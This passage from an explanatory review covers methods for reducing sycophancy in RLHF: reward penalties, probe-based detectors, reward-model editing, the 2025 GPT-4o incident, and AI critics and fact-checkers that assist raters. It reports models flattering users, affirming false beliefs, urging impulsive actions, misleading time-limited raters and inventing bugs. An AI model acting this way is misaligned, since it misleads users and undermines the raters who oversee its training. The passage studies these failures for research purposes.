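Subtracting a penalty c from the reward of every agreeing answer divides m₁ by e^(βc). Training leaves the odds of agreement unchanged if this brings m₁ down to m₀, which requires

c = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₀ is already larger, the penalty is zero. In the example with averages of 3 and 2, the penalty is ln 1.5 = 0.41, which reduces the 3 to 2 and lowers agreement from 60% back to 50%.

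Every agreeing answer loses the same amount of reward, so training still favors clear answers over muddled ones, both among answers that agree with the false belief and among those that correct it. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the original model, the one trained with this uniform penalty is the closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

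Using an error model can lead to a larger correction than the minimal penalty. In the running example, a pull of 1.0 toward agreement puts the wrong answer 0.41 ahead. Subtracting the full pull would put the correct answer 0.59 ahead, while the minimal penalty subtracts only 0.41 and leaves the two answers tied. Developers can calculate the 0.41 from the reward model's scores without knowing how much of the raters' preference is bias. They still need the normative assumption that agreeing with a false belief is a mistake.

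The drawback of this simplicity is that any sycophancy in the original model remains. If the original model agreed with a false belief 90% of the time, the penalized model will too. This is a serious limitation, because the models Yang and colleagues tested were already highly sycophantic before preference training.

The penalty also requires knowing which user beliefs are false, because it applies only to prompts that contain one. If it applied to every prompt, it would discourage agreement with users who are right. Developers can identify false beliefs on factual questions that have reference labels, but they could also train on those labels directly. On moral and personal questions, they would have to take a side to decide which beliefs are false.

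Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the results might not apply to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest one penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, large enough to keep the average rate of agreement from rising. Some prompts will get too little correction. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the original model agrees half the time on each. If β = 1 and the ratio m₁/m₀ is 3 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, ordinary training would raise agreement to 75% on the first and leave it at 50% on the second. A shared penalty of 0.55 would bring the average back to 50%, but agreement would be 63% on the first prompt and 37% on the second.

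Developers would also need an automatic detector for answers that agree with the user. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse that belief through selective emphasis. A strongly optimized model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Answers that agree in these ways would avoid the penalty and keep whatever reward the raters' bias gives them.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They think sycophancy would be fairly easy to reduce with a reliable detector, since developers would be penalizing what the detector measures. It is harder to know whether the penalty would preserve the other benefits of RLHF, and they leave that question to later work.

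### A penalty tested on poems

The earlier paper *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) shows that a penalty of this general kind can work. Papadatos and Freedman used a linear probe as the detector. They trained the probe, a weighted sum of the reward model's internal activations, to give sycophantic answers a positive score and other answers a negative one, and subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward.

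The probe was trained on about 400 examples. Some were opinions about language research, where agreeing with the user always counted as sycophantic. A probe trained on those alone would have penalized all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. The researchers therefore added questions about movie reviews, modeled on those of Wei and colleagues. These had known answers, and agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. From them, the probe learned to distinguish agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with a mistaken one. It classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

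In the main test, the model OpenChat-3.5 commented on each of 300 poems three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they liked the poem, and once after the user said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each of the last two comments was more positive than the first. A model that ignored the user's opinion would be equally likely to become more positive in either case. For comparison, a related model trained with RLHF became more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it.

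The researchers generated up to 32 comments per request and picked the one with the highest reward. With UltraRM, a reward model trained on both human and AI-generated comparisons, picking from more comments made the feedback more sycophantic. When they subtracted the probe's score from the reward, picking from more comments made the feedback less sycophantic.

A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, though the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may lack the bias because its training comparisons came from AI models rather than people, or because it was too small to learn the bias.

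Shapira and colleagues cite this experiment as support for a shared penalty, but it did not use their formula. Papadatos and Freedman set the size of the penalty by hand, so that it typically varied between comments three quarters as much as the reward did. They had also trained the probe on feedback about other poems, which made the test easier. The experiment measured how positive the comments were, not whether they were accurate or useful, so a penalty that made every comment lukewarm would have scored well.

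### Removing agreement from a reward model

More recent work shows that penalizing agreement can have drawbacks. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available. They took questions that each model could answer correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one 24% to 63% of the time.

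The researchers tried to remove this bias by editing the model's activations. They found a direction for agreement by subtracting one average activation from another, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues did, and removed it before the model calculated its reward.

They measured two effects. One was how often a reward model "caved" to a wrong suggestion on a question it could have answered. The other was how often a correct suggestion helped it on a question it would have gotten wrong. These are the results on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks:

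| Reward model | Caves to a wrong user, before → after | Helped by a correct user, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

Caving became less common in all five models, but correct suggestions lost even more of their influence. On a set of school mathematics questions, the edit raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's caving rate from 75.6% to 88.7% and reduced how often correct suggestions helped, from 96.3% to 27.6%.

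Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful information in these models. The choice of examples may also matter, because their direction separated agreement from disagreement whether or not the user was right, while the probe in the poem experiment learned from examples that distinguished right users from wrong ones. Nobody measured whether that probe preserved helpful agreement.

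The same kind of edit worked better on simpler biases, such as preferences about an answer's length or its position in a list. Developers had trained newer reward models not to favor long answers, and in some cases this overcorrected, so that the models penalized long answers instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose a correct answer over an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was wordy. Removing the direction for length raised the rate for wordy answers to 75.5%.

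Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) describes a length penalty that shortened a model's answers, as intended, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The paper proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that has overcorrected or strengthened another bias. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every answer, because training leads the model to write answers that were not in the test set. Developers who penalize agreement therefore need to examine the trained model's own answers and check them for other problems besides sycophancy.

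### What happened to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail and adds that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

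OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check," and that the thumbs data probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

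OpenAI did not say how it weighted these signals, but a made-up example shows how a modest change in the weights could matter. Suppose the main signal puts a correcting answer 0.5 ahead and the thumbs signal puts an agreeing answer 1.0 ahead. Correction leads by 0.2 if the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, but agreement leads by 0.1 if the split is 60% and 40%. At β = 10, training would multiply the odds of agreement by 0.14 in the first case and by 2.7 in the second.

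The checks before release did not stop the update:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good, but none used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model felt slightly off, but the testing did not specifically flag sycophancy |

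OpenAI gave the positive numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call." The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on that kind of feedback. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in the trial.

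The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

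The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more people try models before release. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to quantify and the user trials look good. Several of these remedies help detect a bad model but don't correct the ratings.

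OpenAI later added a sycophancy penalty directly to the reward. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes GPT-5's documentation, which describes scoring the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports "significant advances" in reducing sycophancy. Other parts of the training also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the penalty alone.

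### Do people reward agreement more in their own conversations?

Someone who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT is rating an answer to their own message. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement will produce the most sycophantic rewards, because someone who writes a prompt containing a false belief usually holds that belief, while an independent rater may not.

The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture, but the connection is an inference. OpenAI did not compare its users with independent raters. The update changed several things at once, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down data differs from ordinary comparison data in other ways. Users choose which answers to rate and usually judge one answer without seeing an alternative. They may also reward praise because it is pleasant, rather than because it matches what they believe.

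Evidence from existing datasets is also indirect. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that they often favored the more validating answer. But the winning answers were only slightly more likely than the losing ones to agree inappropriately, which is weak support for the conjecture. In Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions, the raters had not written the prompts, and they mostly preferred corrections. The two studies used different questions, answers and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of writing the prompt.

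A direct test would collect prompts that contain false beliefs and have each prompt's author and an independent rater compare the same two answers. Suppose authors chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and independent raters chose it 45% of the time. The reward for the agreeing answer would then be 0.41 higher than for the correcting answer under the authors' ratings, but 0.20 lower under the independent raters' ratings. Training on the authors' ratings would therefore move the model toward agreement, while training on the independent ratings would move it toward correction.

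## Giving raters AI-written critiques and evidence

Developers can also help raters judge better before any rating enters the training data. An AI model, called a critic, reads an answer and lists the flaws it finds. The rater checks each point, discards the ones that are wrong, and then rates the answer. The rest of the training stays the same, so this is a form of signal repair.

The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A rater who would have missed that a program fails on an empty file can confirm it quickly once a critique points to the line. The method also relies on raters checking the critiques, because if they accept every one, the ratings reflect the critic's output instead of their own judgment.

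### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested critiques of summaries that answered a question about a long text, such as where a story takes place. Raters wrote down every flaw they could find. In half of the conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt with a click.

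Some summaries came from the model, some from people writing honestly, and some from people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found these planted flaws 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. To check whether help had made raters accept any complaint, the people who planted the flaws also judged whether each critique was valid. They judged 73% of the critiques from unassisted raters valid and 71% of those from assisted raters, while the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help.

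The critiques also lowered the average rating of the model's summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Raters found a flaw in 54% of cases without the critiques and 78% with them.

The evidence was weaker for comparisons, which RLHF usually relies on. In an earlier experiment, Saunders and colleagues checked single raters' choices against the combined verdict of five unassisted raters. Critiques written by people made the choices significantly more accurate by this standard, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. The standard was imperfect, because if all five raters missed a flaw, a critique that revealed it would have counted as harmful.

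A critic may also fail to explain flaws it detects, and raters can check only the flaws it explains. The model was better at telling good summaries from bad ones by classifying them than by writing critiques, even when people judged how serious each critique was. The gap did not narrow with larger models.

### Bugs in code, real and invented

Two years later OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that critiques code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Raters inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.

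The inserted bugs helped raters recognize a good critique. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to look for, and they agreed much more when they had one. But they were still biased toward their own description of the bug, which was among the critiques they ranked and which they typically scored higher than independent raters did.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than people did. The people were raters who train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

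CriticGPT also invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues compared it with people working alone and with people who started from its critique and edited it:

| Who wrote the critique | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT | More | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | In between |

People working with CriticGPT removed false alarms but did not help it find more problems. Removing false alarms matters because most code in ordinary use has no serious bug. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a rater working alone catches four, making six errors. A critic catches eight but also wrongly reports bugs in 27 of the sound programs. A rater who accepted every critique would make 29 errors, two missed bugs and 27 false alarms. To get back to six errors, the rater would have to reject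 23 of the false alarms.

Developers can make a critic more cautious, but it will then miss more bugs. CriticGPT generates several critiques and selects the one with the highest score, which is the reward model's score plus a bonus for each problem the critique lists. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for RLHF.

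They also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some of the lower ratings may also have come from raters believing a false critique.

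The researchers measured accuracy directly by giving raters 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many solutions from ChatGPT to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but the critic got only one attempt at each and could not spot the bugs. Both critics and the models whose answers they check have become much more capable since 2024.

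Neither OpenAI study included training a model on the assisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They also said it might not, because critics can remove some human biases but may add consistent new ones.

### Dividing fact-checking between people and an AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, examined how accurate assisted raters are and when they should rate at all. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three raters trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference label. The raters in the experiments came from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, and had no particular skill in fact-checking.

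The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could search the web. It split each sentence into separate claims, looked for evidence, selected quotes, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that reached this verdict as the AI's confidence, which was a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

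| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences going to raters | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

An appendix puts the raters' majority vote at 84.7%, which is still below the AI's accuracy.

In the last two rows, the AI's verdict was final whenever its confidence was above 0.62. The other 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total, went to raters. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time, a difference of 10.8 percentage points. Sending these sentences to unassisted raters therefore raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 percentage points.

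Raters who were worse than the AI overall could still improve on it because they did better than it on the sentences it found difficult. Dividing the work this way would not help if people and the AI struggled with the same sentences, or if the AI was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences. Using a range of other thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone.

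### Why quotes helped more than verdicts

The AI was less accurate than people on the 280 difficult sentences, so its help could easily have made them worse. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help at all, using a separate group of about 70 people for each. These are the main results, compared with unassisted raters:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
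|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict | More accurate | Slightly less accurate, not significant |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
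| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with selected quotes significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict benefited more when the AI was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong. This over-reliance occurred even though the display warned that the verdict could be incorrect. Showing the AI's confidence, which was low for all of these sentences, didn't help either.

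A rater who sees only quotes has to draw the conclusion themselves. The quotes were copied word for word from web pages, so they could be accurate and useful even when the AI had reasoned badly from them. When the rater also sees an explanation with a verdict, they get a finished argument, which on these sentences was wrong about 40% of the time.

The opposing arguments, one for each verdict, did not cause over-reliance, but they did not help raters either. They contained twice as much text as any other form of assistance, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides, so raters may have ignored them.

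Paying raters to be accurate did not solve the problem. In a further experiment, raters earned double if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted raters did somewhat better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still repeated its mistakes.

### Why the benefit faded

To reach 91.3%, Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence. They repeated the version with quotes and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted raters in the first round. But many raters in the second round had already practiced the task, so we can't credit the quotes with all of the improvement.

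Practice may account for part of the earlier rise in overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. In a later round, single unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. When the AI's low-confidence sentences went to these raters, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes, so about half of the earlier rise appeared without any assistance.

For these more experienced raters, quotes made no significant difference on the difficult sentences. Seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. This is probably because they had learned to find good evidence themselves, so they gained little from the AI's research but could still be misled by its conclusions. However, the study did not assign raters to different amounts of practice, and some had also done fact-checking for other teams.

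Developers would therefore have to keep testing the assistance as their raters change, because assistance that works in a trial with new recruits may be useless or harmful a few months later.

### Whose errors remain

Accuracy alone can hide a change in the kind of errors that raters make. The results for the 280 difficult sentences make it possible to estimate how often raters' mistakes coincided with the AI's. The last column and the figure of 45% follow from the other published numbers:

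| Help | Accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Share of errors that matched the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 47% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 53% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% | About 72% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning were slightly more accurate than unassisted raters, but most of their remaining errors came from the AI. A persuasive assistant therefore replaces at least some of the rater's errors with its own. This happened much less when raters saw quotes.

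Errors that come from a shared assistant don't average out. When the AI was wrong, unassisted raters were right 61.5% of the time. If they erred independently and found these sentences equally hard, a majority vote of five raters would be right about 71% of the time. Assisted raters were right 45% of the time, and under the same assumptions a vote of five would be right only 41% of the time, so voting would make the result worse.

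Dividing the work by confidence also means that raters can't correct the AI's confident errors. The AI was wrong on roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it judged without a rater, and these make up about three quarters of the errors that remain at 91.3% accuracy. If a developer used these verdicts as a reward, training could teach a chatbot to make the kinds of false statements that the fact-checker confidently accepts. Sending a random sample of high-confidence sentences to skilled raters would at least show what those statements have in common.

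The DeepMind researchers had reference labels, so they could tell when the help had misled raters. They expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI systems surpass the experts who would supply them.

### Missed facts and the wish to be agreed with

Critiques and evidence are best suited to errors that raters make because they can't tell which answer is right. RLHF can make these errors more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the training made models more convincing but hardly more accurate. After it, raters with limited time accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on a reading task and 18 points more often on a programming task.

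The CriticGPT experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether critiques counter this effect. The code with ChatGPT's own mistakes is a poor test, because a rater had already caught each mistake without help. The answers that a first rater had called flawless are a better test, because ChatGPT was trained with RLHF and these answers had satisfied a rater. A second rater who saw a critique found serious problems in some of them, but without reference labels it is unclear how many of the critiques were right.

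How much a critique helps depends on how many raters were fooled and how many were being kind. In the running example, 60 of 100 raters choose the wrong answer. Suppose 50 of them were fooled and 10 knew it was wrong but chose it out of kindness. If a critique corrects four fifths of the fooled raters, only 20 raters still choose the wrong answer, and the correct answer's reward becomes 1.39 higher than the wrong answer's. If instead 10 were fooled and 50 were kind, the same critique leaves 52 raters choosing the wrong answer, and the wrong answer's reward stays 0.08 higher.

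Raters could also learn from a critique that an answer merely repeats what the user believes, which might help those who had not noticed that this was why they liked it. Raters who think kindness matters more than accuracy in a particular conversation would have no reason to change their choice. Saunders and colleagues warn that critiques may not make sense as a training signal on subjective tasks where raters' preferences differ. They suggest that a critic could instead list possible objections and let each rater decide which ones matter. That would produce a clearer record of what raters prefer, including any preference for answers that agree with the user.

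Training the critic can also bring the bias back. Developers who train critics on raters' preferences may get critiques that raters enjoy reading, just as training a model on those preferences may produce flattering answers. For code, developers can limit this by inserting bugs and checking whether the critique finds them, but it is harder to insert a known flaw into advice about a friendship.

### Where experts disagree

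It is less clear how well AI critics work when even experts disagree about what is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict experienced researchers' judgments of proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each, a researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

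Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark 60% of the time. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test is better at showing that models fall short of researchers than at ranking the models against each other.

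Some of the models' errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals moved a model's estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. As critics, these models might tell raters to prefer whichever proposal answered its question more closely.

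The researchers' judgments were also an uncertain standard. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither they nor the AI models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

Another recent test was more favorable to AI judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, about the same as the 0.57 between the experts. But the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another on soundness, which is the quality raters would most need a critic to check. The ideas came from six systems and may have varied more in quality than the proposals in TASTE, which would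 make them easier to rank.

Agreement among several AI judges does not show that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used an AI editor to clarify the rating instructions for a panel of five AI judges, without using human ratings. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people.

Discussion between researchers had mixed results too. Two researchers who had not discussed a proposal together agreed on 53% of preferences before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion. Baig and colleagues used transcripts to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A good critique could clear up many of these cases.

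Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings. A critique could supply evidence on such questions but often could not settle them. In a further 21%, the researchers weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. Neither had necessarily made a mistake that a critique could point out, though a persuasive critique might still bring them to agree by getting both to adopt the priorities it reflected.
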